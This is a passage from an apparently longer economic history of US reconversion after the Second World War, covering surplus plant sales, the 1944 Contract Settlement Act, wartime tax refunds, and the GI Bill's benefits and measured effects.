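The board made one useful choice of speed over competition when it let contractors buy the government-owned machine tools and materials already in their plants, instead of removing them and offering them on the open market. It knew this favored those contractors but judged that delay would do more harm, because the equipment was spread among large and small companies and no single firm was likely to gain a monopoly from it.

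Sales were slow. By the end of May 1945 agencies had declared $1.9 billion of property surplus, measured at its original cost, and nearly two-thirds of that was aircraft. The government had sold aircraft that originally cost $70 million for $17 million, and other goods that cost $287 million for $179 million, or 62 cents on the dollar. By the end of the year the total declared surplus had reached $12.9 billion, and the government had sold only $2.9 billion of it. Officials expected another $33 billion of surplus in 1946.

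By then, responsibility for selling consumer goods had moved from the Treasury to the Department of Commerce and then to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's lending agency. *Postlude to War* contrasts this record with the settlement of cancelled contracts, which went well under the same parent office. Nearly everyone agreed that contractors should be paid quickly, whereas many powerful interests competed over surplus property.

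The slow sales apparently did little harm to employment in the short run. Unemployment was still low in the spring of 1946, when most of the surplus remained unsold, so quick disposal cannot be a main reason the country avoided mass unemployment.

### Aluminum and the Willow Run plant

The aluminum plants gave the government its clearest chance to change an industry through a sale. The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only American producer of new aluminum before the war, and it ran many of the plants the government built to expand supply. In March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolized the market. The OWMR pointed out that summer that the disposal of the plants would affect Alcoa's dominance. Because the government owned the plants, it could choose their next operators without first breaking up a private company.

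Officials required that many of the plants Alcoa had run go to competitors or new firms, according to Garin and Rothbaum (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*. Reynolds Metals, which had started producing aluminum during the war, and the industrialist Henry Kaiser benefited most. The antimonopoly rules slowed the program as a whole, but in this case they helped increase the number of aluminum producers from one before the war to three after reconversion.

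Ford built the very large Willow Run bomber plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, at a cost to the government of $95 million. The company ran the plant during the war but declined to buy it afterward. General Motors eventually bought it and operated it until 2010.

Buyers generally paid much less than the plants had cost to build. Garin and Rothbaum found that 18 large public plants sold by early 1947 brought in about 40 percent of their construction cost on average. Peacetime firms needed less capacity and had to pay for conversion, so the low prices alone do not show that the government sold the plants for too little. The government kept many of the specialized ammunition plants, and private contractors ran them for the military during the Cold War.

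### What the plants did for local incomes

To measure the plants' long-run effects, Garin and Rothbaum used the unusual way their sites were chosen. The military wanted factories spread out, away from the main industrial cities, so that an attack could not cripple supply. Private firms would not pay for large plants in such places, so the government did. Within areas that had enough people, power and transport, the choice of site often depended on which parcel of land came to an official's attention first.

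The two economists compared 90 counties that received new public plants costing at least $10 million in total with 1,400 counties that did not. They left out the 100 counties with the most manufacturing jobs in 1939 and adjusted for population and the share of people living on farms. The two groups had similar incomes and growth before the war, which makes it more credible that the plants caused the later differences.

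In *Do Place-Based Industrial Interventions Help "Left-Behind" Workers?*, a summary of this work, Garin (2025) reports that manufacturing employment in the plant counties rose roughly 30 percent relative to the others just after the postwar conversion. Average pay for manufacturing production workers rose about 10 percent, and median family earnings were 7 to 8 percent higher in the following decades. Retail pay rose much less, so most of the gain came from better factory jobs rather than a general shortage of labor. The share of residents with a job hardly changed.

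Higher average pay in these counties could mean only that better-paid people had moved in. To check this, Garin and Rothbaum linked Social Security records, the 1940 census and later tax returns, and followed people born in these counties between 1922 and 1940 wherever they moved. Men from the plant counties earned about $1,200 (2.5 percent) more a year from 1969 to 1984, in 2020 dollars. Sons of the poorest families gained about $1,800, while sons of the richest gained nothing. Women's own earnings did not rise. The gains went mostly to men who stayed in their home county and did not depend on a man's age when the plant arrived, so the likely cause was access to better jobs as adults rather than a better childhood.

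These results concern people who were mostly children in 1945, not the workers who lost war jobs that year. They also compare building and running a plant with having no plant, so they cannot show whether a faster or better-designed sale would have helped more. They do not prove that the country as a whole gained, since some of the activity might otherwise have taken place elsewhere. Garin and Rothbaum cite earlier research by Price Fishback and Joseph Cullen, who found that counties with more war supply contracts per person grew in population but not in economic activity per person. Those contracts could end with the war, but most of the new plants kept operating.

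Garin warns against expecting the same results from a new factory today. The war plants needed many untrained workers and taught them on the job. By 1946 union contracts covered more than 80 percent of production workers in the war-related industries, and foreign competitors were weak for years afterward. Recent programs that pay large firms to open plants in struggling regions have often added local jobs without raising the incomes or employment of the residents they were meant to help.

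## Settling cancelled war contracts and supporting company finances

The government could take years to sell its war plants without putting many people out of work, but it needed to pay firms for cancelled contracts much sooner. To hire people for civilian production, a company needed floor space and cash for wages and materials, and the war had taken up much of both. According to *Postlude to War*, firms had put a substantial part of their cash and credit into raw materials, parts and half-finished war goods. The government paid promptly for goods they delivered, but when it cancelled a contract, the firm had to wait for the rest of its money until officials had worked out exactly what they owed. Even a firm with plenty of cash might have a plant full of government-owned machines and half-built equipment, and it could not easily restart its normal production until it bought them or the government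 took them away.

In April 1943 a cutback in orders at International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery, drew public attention to the problem of settling cancelled war contracts. That June the War Department asked Congress for wider powers to make advance payments on cancelled contracts, and hoped its short bill would pass quickly. Bertram Gross, who directed the staff of the Senate subcommittee on war contracts, describes in *The Role of Congress in Contract Termination* how its members came to see that they could not deal with advances without also deciding how to set the final payment and what to do with the leftover materials. In November 1943 Byrnes set up a Joint Contract Termination Board to agree on common rules for the agencies that bought war goods, and Baruch and Hancock put most of its preliminary conclusions into their report.

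The Contract Settlement Act became law on July 1, 1944. The act, *To provide for the settlement of claims arising from terminated war contracts* (U.S. Congress, 1944), created an Office of Contract Settlement, whose director made rules for all the purchasing agencies. The agencies' own staff negotiated with the firms.

### From cancellation notice to final payment

An agency had to warn a firm of a cancellation as far ahead as it could without buying goods it no longer needed, and the firm had to notify its own suppliers immediately. An agency that told a firm to stop work without cancelling the contract had to cover the firm's costs. After 30 days the firm could treat the stoppage as a cancellation.

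The firm then drew up a termination claim, which could include the cost of work on the cancelled part of the contract, a reasonable profit on that work, storage costs, and the accounting and legal fees of settling the claim. Interest accrued at 2.5 percent a year, starting 30 days after the cancellation took effect. The firm could not claim for losses on other contracts or for the cost of converting its plant to other uses. Agencies had to follow these principles when they set the amount themselves, and generally used them as a guide when they negotiated.

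While the claim was pending, the firm could apply for interim financing, meaning advances, partial payments or loans to tide it over until the settlement. Congress told the agencies to provide it within 30 days of a proper application. If the money came as a payment, the usual amount was:

- 100 percent of the contract price of acceptable finished items
- 90 percent of the cost of materials, parts, direct labor and factory overhead for the cancelled work
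- a reasonable percentage of other allowable costs, such as administration
- anything more that the agency thought the firm needed
- minus any earlier advances on the cancelled work that the firm had not yet paid off

A firm whose records were too poor for a quick count could instead receive up to 90 percent of its estimated costs. To discourage inflated figures, Congress set a penalty of 6 percent of any overstatement. If an advance exceeded the final settlement, the firm had to repay the difference on demand, with interest at 6 percent a year.

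Agencies had to settle by agreement wherever feasible. A settlement of more than $50,000 needed the approval of a review board of at least three people, but it went through if the board did not act within 30 days. Neither side could then reopen it except for fraud, by mutual consent or under the separate law against excessive war profits. Officials who approved payments were not personally liable for mistakes unless they had committed fraud, so they had less reason to delay for fear of having to repay the Treasury themselves.

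To clear its plant, a firm listed the materials it wanted the government to take, and the agency had 60 days to remove them or arrange storage. If the agency missed the deadline, the firm could remove and store them itself at the government's expense and risk. The firm could also demand that the government remove any government-owned machines within 60 days. Agencies could not delay a settlement past the 60 days just because the leftover materials were still unsold.

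If the firm and the agency could not agree, the firm could demand a written decision, which the agency had to produce within 90 days. The agency then had 30 days to pay at least 90 percent of the amount it decided on, less any interim financing, even if the firm wanted more. The firm could appeal to an Appeal Board, whose members sat in various parts of the country, or go to court. The firm had to prove it was owed more, and the board or court could lower the award as well as raise it.

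### An example

Suppose a firm has a Navy contract to make 10,000 pumps at $100 each. The Navy cancels it after the firm has delivered 6,000 pumps and received payment for them. Another 1,000 are finished but undelivered. The firm has spent $100,000 on materials, labor and factory overhead for the remaining 3,000, and $10,000 on administration. It also has $40,000 left from an earlier advance. The Navy agrees to pay half the administrative costs immediately.

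| Item | Amount | Interim payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 finished pumps at the contract price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Materials, labor and factory overhead on unfinished pumps | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Administrative costs | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Earlier advance | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Total | $170,000 | $155,000 |

Suppose the two sides later agree on a profit of 6 percent, or $6,600, on the $110,000 the firm spent on unfinished work, plus $4,000 for accountants. Leaving interest aside, the Navy owes $180,600 in all and makes a final payment of $25,600, so the firm has received about 86 percent of its money before the negotiations end. If it had overstated its materials by $20,000, it would have owed a $1,200 penalty.

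### Guaranteed loans

A firm could also take out a bank loan that the government guaranteed against loss. Agencies had guaranteed loans for war production, known as V loans, since 1942, but Gross doubted that these guarantees would help most firms after a cancellation. Each loan required negotiations among the agency, the bank, the borrower and the Federal Reserve, and the banks often set harsh conditions. Agencies had guaranteed only 4,700 V loans by the time he wrote. Loans of more than $1 million made up 90 percent of the amount authorized, and loans of less than $100,000 made up 0.2 percent.

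The new law let agencies guarantee loans, known as termination loans or T-loans, to firms that had already received a cancellation notice. Agencies could also lend directly. Lindsay Warren, the Comptroller General, had noticed that an earlier War Department draft would have allowed guarantees for much more than a firm's claim, which would have let the department use war funds to pay for peacetime production. The final law required firms to repay their interim financing by the time they received the final payment, though an agency could allow longer if necessary.

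### The dispute over speed and audit

Warren headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, and his main objection was to the agencies settling their own contracts. On September 20, 1943, he wrote to Senator James Murray, whose subcommittee was studying the problem, that this would lead to untold waste. He wanted a law giving him full authority over the final settlements.

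Warren's argument had some force because the officials who settled a contract often worked for the agency that had signed it, knew the firm well and might hope to work for it later. The agencies replied that a full audit of every contract would take too long. Baruch and Hancock agreed, warning that auditing must not "cripple the Nation into a panic". They wanted Warren's office to check only the arithmetic and reopen a settlement if it found fraud.

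Gross thought the two sides exaggerated the difference between negotiation and audit. A negotiator has to look at a firm's figures, and an auditor has to use judgment, for example on how much of a factory's overhead belongs to one contract. But there was a real choice about whether someone outside the agency should check a settlement before or after the firm was paid.

Warren had allies in the House of Representatives. *War contracts settlement act* (May, 1944), a House Military Affairs Committee report from March 1944, dealt with a bill to put a War Contracts Settlement Board inside the GAO. Congress decided against this, and the act it passed let the GAO examine a settlement only after it was final. The GAO could check that the payments matched the agreement and look for signs that the firm had obtained the settlement by fraud, but it could not overturn a settlement for being too generous.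 If Warren was convinced of fraud, he reported the case to the Department of Justice, and the contracting agency could withhold the money involved during the investigation.

Congress combined this late check with heavy penalties. A firm that made a fraudulent claim had to return what it had received, pay 25 percent of any amount it had sought but not received, and pay $2,000 for each offense plus double the government's losses. Firms had to keep records of contracts worth $25,000 or more for at least five years.

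Prior approval by the GAO would probably have been slow. According to GAO's own history, it had a backlog of about 35 million payment vouchers at the end of the war, even though its staff was close to its peak of almost 15,000. The War Department cancelled 70,848 contracts in August 1945 alone. Warren could have hired more auditors or checked only the largest settlements in advance, but he would have had to set up that system while firms were waiting for their money.

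Comptroller General Lindsay Warren was right that some firms would cheat. *Shocking Fraud In U.S. War Contracts* (Chronicle, Levin, 1949), a news report in a New Zealand paper, covers his report to Congress in August 1949. The GAO had examined 9,195 cases and found fraud in at least 472, or about 5 percent. Improper payments in those cases totaled $6.28 million, an average of about $13,000 per case. Some firms had concealed or falsified their costs. Others had given jobs to officials who helped them, and in one scheme government representatives received 20 percent of the contract price.

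Warren called these cases only a sampling and would not estimate the total. Nobody can scale the figures up without knowing whether his staff picked cases at random or targeted suspicious firms. The figures also leave out honest overpayments, which the GAO had no power to reverse. The country therefore never got a full account of what the quick settlements cost.

### Claims from subcontractors

Most of the debate in Washington was about prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, but many more firms were subcontractors, which supplied a prime contractor or another subcontractor. Their claims had to go back up the chain of firms through which their orders had come. Gross compared this to a bucket brigade. A claim might start with a parts maker in Peoria, then go to a firm in Hartford and the prime contractor in Philadelphia before it reached a government office. Each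 firm's accountants might check it again. The firm in Hartford might not know which of its customers' contracts the parts were for.

Payments back down the chain were just as uncertain. The firm in Philadelphia might be slow to pass the money on, and if the one in Hartford closed after the war, the firm in Peoria would have nobody to claim from. Gross called firms left in that position "termination orphans". The head of the Smaller War Plants Corporation, the federal agency for small war suppliers, told the Senate subcommittee that most subcontracts seemed to have no cancellation clause. Some of the clauses that did exist reportedly entitled the supplier to no more than the scrap value of its stock.

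Congress required agencies to apply the same principles of fair compensation to subcontractors as to prime contractors, and to amend contracts that did not provide for it. Agencies also had to review settlements between firms as little as the public interest allowed, and let reliable prime contractors settle with their suppliers without prior approval. An agency could buy a subcontractor's claim and pay the subcontractor directly. If a subcontractor could not get its money any other way, the agency could pay it even if another firm had already received the same sum. The director could also have one agency settle all of a firm's claims, so a manufacturer with Army, Navy and Maritime Commission orders did not have to negotiate with each.

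Many of these powers were optional, so subcontractors still depended on officials being willing to use them. Gross had wanted subcontractors to have the right to appeal to the agency against the firm above them, but Congress let them take such disputes to the Appeal Board only if the other firm agreed.

Companies had a legal right to compensation for cancelled work, but their employees had no such right and had only whatever unemployment insurance their state provided. Gross had suggested that the government reimburse employers for dismissal pay of up to one month's wages and that employers report layoffs to the local employment office. Congress left dismissal pay off its list of allowable costs, though the director could allow costs not on the list.

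### Contract cancellation after 1918

The government had faced the same task after the First World War, with fewer rules and a war production program less than a tenth as large. Officials had often ordered production by letter, telegram or phone and left the formal contract for later. When the war ended, firms that had relied on these orders had no valid contract to enforce. Congress fixed this with the Dent Act of March 1919, which recognized informal commitments made in good faith and gave subcontractors first claim on the settlement money paid to their prime contractors. But the act came almost four months after the armistice, when the firms had already stopped work.

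Firms with valid contracts could also be in a weak position. The Dorris Motor Car Company made aircraft engine parts under a contract that the government could cancel at the end of the war with 30 days' notice, if it paid for everything delivered up to then. On December 14, 1918, the Ordnance Department told the company to suspend work. The claims board in St. Louis would not recommend paying anything unless Dorris accepted the suspension. Dorris agreed to a settlement and received its money, but the dispute continued until the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 1926.

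Under the 1944 rules, a firm in this position could have treated the suspension as a cancellation after 30 days and demanded a written decision. It could then have collected at least 90 percent of what the agency thought it owed while disputing the rest. The new act also covered informal orders from the start. Agencies had to pay fair compensation to anyone who had supplied war goods in good faith without a formal contract, and they could not refuse to pay because of a technical defect in a contract. Byrnes's office had also approved a standard cancellation clause in early 1944 for contracting officers to put in their supply contracts.

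### Results by early 1946

The main test came in August 1945, when cancellations began a few days before the surrender. According to Time magazine's year-end review of reconversion, the armed services sent 30,000 telegrams in the week after Hiroshima. The Office of Contract Settlement had spent the previous year training staff from government agencies and industry to handle the claims.

By the end of 1945 the agencies had cancelled 303,000 contracts since the start of the war and settled 83 percent of them, leaving 52,000. By value they had settled a little less than half of the $64 billion total. *Postlude to War* calls this total "claims", but Time used "original commitments" for similar figures in 1946, so it was probably the value of the goods on order. In that case the firms were owed much less, because they had not yet made most of those goods.

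The agencies had dealt with the small and simple contracts first. Time reported that 23,900 contracts remained unsettled at the end of March 1946, with original commitments of $24.3 billion, or about $1 million each. The average for all the contracts cancelled by the end of 1945 was roughly $210,000.

Advances, partial payments and guaranteed loans of all kinds stood at $2.5 billion at the end of 1945. *Postlude to War* judges that the payments and T-loans provided more than adequate interim financing. Fewer than 6 percent of plant clearance requests took longer than 60 days, and the shortage of storage space that officials had feared did not occur.

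These figures are good, but they come from the government's own history and appear to cover only prime contracts, so they do not show how quickly money reached subcontractors. They also do not show how much the act did for employment. The $2.5 billion might have been small because settlements were quick, or because many firms had saved enough during the war to manage without help. Firms had rehired widely by the spring of 1946, while many of the largest contracts were still unsettled, which suggests that they did not need a final settlement to hire. Early payments and cleared factory floors probably mattered more.

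Some plants hardly needed contract settlements or financial support. According to Time's review, two men at the Budd company's factory in Philadelphia were welding bomb fins on the morning of August 16, 1945, when the assembly line stopped. Within minutes the company had moved them to another line to weld car bodies, and the first body came off that line a day later. Other plants took weeks or months to convert and needed cash in the meantime.

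### The excess profits tax and carry-back refunds

The tax system also supported companies. During the war the United States charged an excess profits tax on corporate profits above a normal level, which a company could base on its prewar earnings or its invested capital. In 1944 and 1945 the rate was 95 percent, but the government credited companies with a tenth of the tax, which reduced the effective rate to 85.5 percent.

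The tax was meant to raise money and limit war profits, but it also made labor very cheap for the companies that paid it. An extra dollar of wages cut such a company's taxable profit by a dollar and its tax bill by 85.5 cents. Hagen and Kirkpatrick therefore estimated that, until the end of 1945, the net cost of extra labor was 14.5 percent of the wage bill. A company that kept 1,000 idle workers for ten weeks at $50 a week would have paid them $500,000, but its after-tax profits would have fallen by only $72,500.

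Through tax carry-backs, the government in effect shared the cost of a bad year of conversion with companies that had made good profits in the war. Since 1942 a company had been able to set a loss against its profits from the previous two years and claim a refund of tax for those years. It could do much the same with an unused excess profits credit, which arose when its profit was below the normal level. A company that had paid the top rate on large profits in 1944 and lost $1 million in 1946 might recover up to $855,000.

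A refund was of little use during conversion if it arrived years later, after the tax authorities had checked the company's accounts. Gross mentioned a proposal to speed up these refunds and thought Congress might well adopt it, with safeguards. Congress did so in the Tax Adjustment Act of July 1945. Companies could apply for a provisional refund, and the Bureau of Internal Revenue had to decide each application within 90 days, based on a limited examination. It could fully check the figures later and recover any overpayment. Congress had taken the same approach to cancelled contracts, paying most of the money quickly and leaving detailed audits for later.

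### Did the tax rules keep workers employed?

Hagen thought they had helped to save the almost one million jobs at durable-goods makers that his forecast for late 1945 had missed. But he only presumed the tax was part of the reason, and had no figures to separate its effect from that of other motives. These companies expected strong demand and a labor shortage, so many would probably have kept their skilled workers anyway.

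The tax clearly was not enough by itself to prevent layoffs. Aircraft, ammunition and shipbuilding companies were subject to it and still laid off huge numbers of workers that summer. Even at 14.5 cents on the dollar, companies had little reason to keep workers they had no future use for. The tax could help a company pay people through a gap of a few weeks or months if the company had a civilian product to make afterward.

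Congress repealed the tax from January 1946, a year earlier than Hagen had assumed, which offers a rough test of whether the tax was the main reason companies kept surplus workers. The ordinary corporate tax was then at most 38 percent, so an extra dollar of wages cost a profitable company at least 62 cents, more than four times as much as in December. If the tax had been the main reason, many layoffs should have followed. But civilian employment rose from about 49.3 million in the last quarter of 1945 to about 51.2 million in the first quarter of 1946. This total includes newly hired veterans, so it could hide some layoffs, and companies that were losing money could still use the carry-back. Many of the retained workers may also have had real work to do by then, which is what a temporary subsidy should achieve.

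The repeal also gave companies a reason to delay sales. A company gained by paying wages in 1945, when they reduced its excess profits tax, and by selling its goods in 1946, when it could keep more of the profit. Time's review noted at the end of 1945 that consumers and cartoonists were blaming the repeal for goods that companies held back until the new year. The tax rules may therefore have encouraged companies to keep workers that autumn while delaying the sale of some of the goods those workers were making.

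## The GI Bill and the weaker help for war workers

By the summer of 1945, companies could claim payment for cancelled contracts and quick refunds of wartime taxes. Help for individuals depended on whether they had served in the armed forces. A discharged soldier had a right to cash, up to a year of unemployment pay, a paid education and a government guarantee on a loan. A riveter who lost her job when a bomber plant closed had only her state's unemployment insurance, if it covered her.

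Most of the veterans' benefits came from the Servicemen's Readjustment Act, known as the GI Bill, which Roosevelt signed on June 22, 1944. It contained several programs that helped different veterans at different times, though people often remember it as a college program. According to *The G.I. Bill of Rights*, the Social Security Administration's analysis of the new law, a veteran needed at least 90 days of active service since September 16, 1940, and a discharge that was not dishonorable to qualify. Those who had left early because of a disability from their service did not need the 90 days.

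| Program | Original benefit | Veterans who used it | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readjustment allowances | $20 a week for up to 52 weeks | 58 percent | Nearly $4 billion |
| Education and training | Up to $500 a year for tuition and books, plus $50 or $75 a month | 51 percent | About $14.5 billion |
| Loan guarantees | Guarantee of half a loan, up to $2,000 | 28 percent (home loans, by 1955) | Losses on defaults, plus one year's interest on the guaranteed part |

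The usage figures come from a 1956 presidential commission, whose data *World War II Service and the GI Bill* (Collins and Zimran, 2024) reproduces. The same data show that in 1946 most spending on veterans went on readjustment allowances and mustering-out pay, a cash payment on discharge. Education became the largest item only in 1947. When unemployment peaked in the spring of 1946, most of the aid to veterans was therefore simple cash payments.

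### Leaving the forces

In May 1945 the Army announced a points system for deciding who went home first. A soldier earned one point for each month of service since September 1940 and another for each month overseas. Each campaign star or combat decoration was worth five points, and each child under 18 was worth 12, up to three children. At first a soldier needed 85 points to leave. Someone with three years in the Army, including 18 months overseas, two campaign stars and one child had 76 points (36 + 18 + 10 + 12) and had to wait. After Japan surrendered, the Army lowered the required score in steps.

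The points did not depend on whether a soldier had a job to return to. An electrician whose old employer wanted him back could wait overseas for months while a man with no job in prospect went home. But soldiers could check the rule for themselves, which mattered when millions of them were impatient to leave.

Congress created mustering-out pay in February 1944, four months before the GI Bill. Veterans with an honorable discharge received $100 if they had served for less than 60 days, $200 if they had served longer but only in the United States, and $300 if they had gone overseas. The government paid the first $100 at discharge and the rest in monthly installments of $100.

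Veterans also had a right to their old job, or a similar one, if they were still qualified and applied within 40 days of leaving the service. Local draft boards helped them claim it. This did not help people who had entered the forces straight from school or unemployment. It also created no extra jobs, since an employer might have to move or dismiss the person who had filled the post.

The GI Bill required the United States Employment Service to assign a veterans' representative to each state. The House wanted to transfer the part of the service that dealt with veterans to the Veterans' Administration, but Congress kept the service whole, so the same local offices served veterans and civilians.

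### Readjustment allowances

Veterans nicknamed the readjustment allowance "52-20". A veteran earned eight weeks of it for each of the first three months of service and four weeks for each further month, up to 52 weeks. Anyone who had served more than nine and a half months could therefore receive the maximum of $1,040.

Claimants had to register at a public employment office and be able and available to work. If they quit a suitable job, refused one or skipped a free training course without good cause, they could lose up to five weeks' allowance, and more if they did it again. Wages above $3 a week reduced the $20 weekly allowance dollar for dollar, so a veteran who earned $10 a week from part-time work received $13 from the government.

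Congress made different rules for self-employed veterans. If they earned less than $100 in a month, the government paid the difference, without any job-search conditions. A farmer could live on this while waiting for his first harvest, but the system relied heavily on honest reporting. In 1946 General Omar Bradley, the head of the Veterans' Administration, complained about abuse of the allowances.

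About nine million veterans shared nearly $4 billion in allowances, or around $440 each, which would pay for 22 weeks at the full rate. The average claimant therefore used less than half of the maximum, though some people certainly treated the allowance as a paid holiday.

Congress made the payment easier to run by choosing a flat rate. The Senate had wanted to pay $15 to $25 a week depending on the number of dependents, and the House had wanted $20 for no more than 26 weeks. The final law combined the House's rate with the Senate's 52 weeks. It also let veterans draw the allowance while receiving mustering-out pay, which the Senate's bill would have ruled out. A soldier back from Europe without a job could receive $560 in his first three months at home, made up of $300 in mustering-out pay and $260 in allowances.

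### Education and training

Any veteran could take a refresher or retraining course of up to a year. Those who entered the service at 25 or younger could also start a full course of study, for one year plus the length of their service, up to four years in all. Older veterans at first had to show that the war had interrupted their education, but Congress dropped that requirement in December 1945.

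The Veterans' Administration paid up to $500 a year to the school for tuition, books and fees. The student received a living allowance, originally $50 a month, or $75 with dependents. Congress raised these allowances to $65 and $90 in December 1945, and raised them again in 1948. In *Going to War and Going to College*, Bound and Turner (1999) note that $500 covered the charges at Harvard. They calculate that the living allowance replaced about half of the income a single man gave up by not working, and about 70 percent of what a married man gave up.

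A school year could cost the government about as much as a year of unemployment pay. At 1946 rates, an unmarried student who used the full $500 received another $585 over nine months, for a total of $1,085. Readjustment allowances for 52 weeks came to $1,040.

Total college enrollment rose from 1.3 million in 1939 to more than 2 million in 1946, and veterans made up about 70 percent of male students in the years after the war. In all, about 2.2 million veterans went to college under the GI Bill. Most of those who used its education benefit, however, finished high school, studied at trade schools, trained on farms or learned on the job instead. Sixty percent of veterans under 25 at discharge used the benefit, compared with 25 percent of those aged 35 or over.

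A veteran in on-the-job training earned a wage and could also receive a reduced living allowance. This let employers hire inexperienced people at a lower cost, and some employers claimed the subsidy for jobs that needed hardly any training. Congress tightened the rules in 1946.

The payments to schools had a similar weakness. A veteran could enroll at any institution that the state education agency or the Veterans' Administration had approved, and Congress barred federal agencies from supervising what it taught. Bound and Turner point out that the government paid the whole bill up to $500, so differences in tuition below that level cost the student nothing. A school could raise its fees up to that limit without losing veterans. Many for-profit trade schools opened after the war to collect this money, and congressional investigators later found overcharging and poor teaching. For veterans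 of the Korean War, Congress stopped paying schools and gave students a larger monthly allowance instead, so that those who chose an expensive school paid the extra cost themselves.

### Loan guarantees

Under the GI Bill, the government guaranteed loans to veterans instead of lending the money itself. If a veteran failed to repay a private or public lender, the government would cover up to half of the loan, and at most $2,000. Congress raised the maximum to $4,000 in 1945. The loan could pay for a home, a farm, farm equipment or business property. Interest could not exceed 4 percent, and the borrower had to repay within 20 years. The government also paid the first year's interest on the guaranteed part, which came to $80 on $2,000 at 4 percent.

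Before guaranteeing a loan, officials had to check that the price was reasonable and that the veteran could afford the payments. For a farm or business, they also had to judge whether the veteran had the experience to succeed. But a lender still had to agree to make the loan, so bankers could turn a veteran away.

### Why comparing veterans with nonveterans misleads

In surveys taken decades after the war, veterans had more education than men of the same age who had not served. The GI Bill does not explain the whole difference, because the armed forces had rejected many men for poor health, mental illness or illiteracy, and those men would have been less likely to go to college anyway.

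Collins and Zimran measured how future veterans differed from other men before the draft began by linking the records of about 1.5 million men in the 1940 census to their records in 1950. Among men born in the United States between 1922 and 1927 to American-born fathers, those who later served were almost 10 percentage points more likely to be in school in 1940. Black men who later served had completed nearly 1.5 more grades than other Black men their age. For work, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Among older men, future veterans were less likely to have had a job in 1940, partly because draft boards often excused men who worked in war industries or farming.

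Bound and Turner got around part of this problem by comparing men born at slightly different times. More than three-quarters of white men born between 1920 and the middle of 1926 served in the war. The share then fell steeply, because men born after the third quarter of 1927 turned 18 only after Japan had surrendered. These groups of men, or cohorts, grew up in much the same conditions, and mostly their dates of birth decided whether they served. If military service and the GI Bill increased college attendance, men born slightly too late to serve should have fallen below the long-term upward trend in education. The effect on each veteran is then:

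Effect = shortfall in education compared with the trend ÷ fall in the share who served

Suppose 75 percent of one cohort served and 25 percent of a slightly younger one did, and the younger men's college graduation rate was 2 percentage points below the trend. Dividing those 2 points by the difference in service rates, 0.5, would mean that service raised a man's chance of graduating by 4 percentage points.

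The Korean War complicates this calculation. Many men who were too young for the Second World War fought in Korea and received their own GI Bill, so the comparison group had benefits too. Bound and Turner therefore treated their simplest cohort estimate as a lower limit and also made estimates that allowed for service in Korea. Their results for white men were:

| Method | Extra years of college | Extra college graduates (percentage points) |
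|---|---|---|
| Veterans and nonveterans born in the same year | 0.4 to 0.5 | 8 |
| The same comparison among high school graduates, averaged over all veterans | 0.2 | 4 |
| Cohorts born from 1923 to 1928 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Longer span of cohorts, allowing for Korean War service | 0.23 to 0.28 | 5 to 6 |

Bound and Turner prefer the last row, which suggests that the simple comparison exaggerated the effect by roughly half. A rise of 5 or 6 percentage points was still large when few men had degrees. Thomas Lemieux and David Card found a similar effect of 0.27 to 0.46 years in Canada. French speakers there could act as a comparison group because relatively few of them served, and the Korean War mattered much less.

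None of these studies can separate the GI Bill from military service itself, since every eligible man had served. The war took men out of education for years, but it may also have given some of them skills or ambitions they would otherwise have lacked. The estimates also best describe the youngest veterans, although most veterans were born before 1922 and were less likely to study. They measure the effect of service on one man with everything else unchanged, so if veterans took scarce college places from other people, the gain for the country was smaller.

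### Who gained from the education benefit

In a 2003 study that Collins and Zimran summarize, Marcus Stanley used a different test, comparing Korean War veterans who qualified for benefits with veterans who did not because they entered the service after a cutoff date in 1955. He estimated that service and benefits together had raised college graduation by 4 to 7 percentage points among Second World War veterans born in the mid-1920s. Most of the gain went to men from families of above-average socioeconomic status. Stanley called the GI Bill's effect on college education "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

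The Veterans' Administration paid for college, but a man needed a high school education to take full advantage of it, and only about half of the older white men in Collins and Zimran's sample had finished high school by 1940. Those who had finished could often have afforded some college without the benefit.

Collins and Zimran used the 1950 census, taken just before the United States entered the Korean War, to compare veterans with nonveterans who had matched them in 1940 in education, county and family background. By 1950 younger white veterans had completed about 0.4 more grades of schooling than similar nonveterans, and older white veterans about 0.2 more. The gains were generally largest for men who had less than nine years of schooling or whose fathers did. Veterans were hardly more likely to have graduated from college, but many were still studying. Younger white veterans were 5 to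 10 percentage points more likely than similar nonveterans to be in school in 1950.

Collins and Zimran do not claim to have proved cause and effect, because two men with the same schooling in 1940 might still have differed in talent or health, and draft boards might have picked the healthier one. Their evidence is better for showing where the gains fell. Studies that look only at degrees miss veterans who finished high school or took a trade course, as most participants did. Veterans had little or no advantage in earnings and jobs, particularly if they were older.

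Women volunteered for service, so researchers cannot use the draft to compare the roughly 330,000 who served with those who did not. *G.I. Jane Goes to College?* (Lennon 2021) used the 1980 census, the first to ask women whether they were veterans, and found that women who had served were 19 percentage points more likely to have attended college. According to the Department of Labor's review of the paper, the main sample contained 9,005 veterans and 247,295 other women, all high school graduates born between 1919 and 1925. The veterans were 7.8 percentage points more likely to have completed four years of college and earned $1,887 more a year.

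Volunteers might already have been more ambitious than other women, so Lennon used differences in the women's ages when the government announced the GI Bill, which affected how much education they later got. Lennon estimated that each year of education the GI Bill produced raised earnings by $1,350, or 11.6 percent. The Labor Department's reviewers rated the evidence as moderate. They noted that the data did not show which women had used the benefits, so the study might understate the effect on those who did.

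### The effect of the home loans

Daniel Fetter applied the cohort method to housing in a 2013 study, which Collins and Zimran also summarize. He compared men who had just turned 18 at the end of the war with men who were about to, and were therefore less likely to qualify for a veteran's loan. The slightly older men were more likely to own their homes in 1960, but the difference had disappeared by the 1970 and 1980 censuses. The loan guarantees helped men buy sooner, but on average they did not create owners out of men who would otherwise have rented for life.

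Buying sooner helped reconversion, however, because it moved spending on houses into the years when the country needed construction jobs. But the loans started slowly, and few veterans had one when unemployment peaked in 1946.

### Exclusion of Black veterans

The GI Bill did not mention race, but Congress left much of the work of running it to state agencies, local offices, colleges and banks. Collins and Zimran observe that Congress did so partly to keep federal agencies from gaining influence over state and local governments, which protected segregation. The military had also restricted Black men's entry and rejected them more often. They were about 20 percentage points less likely than white men to have served, so fewer of them qualified for benefits.

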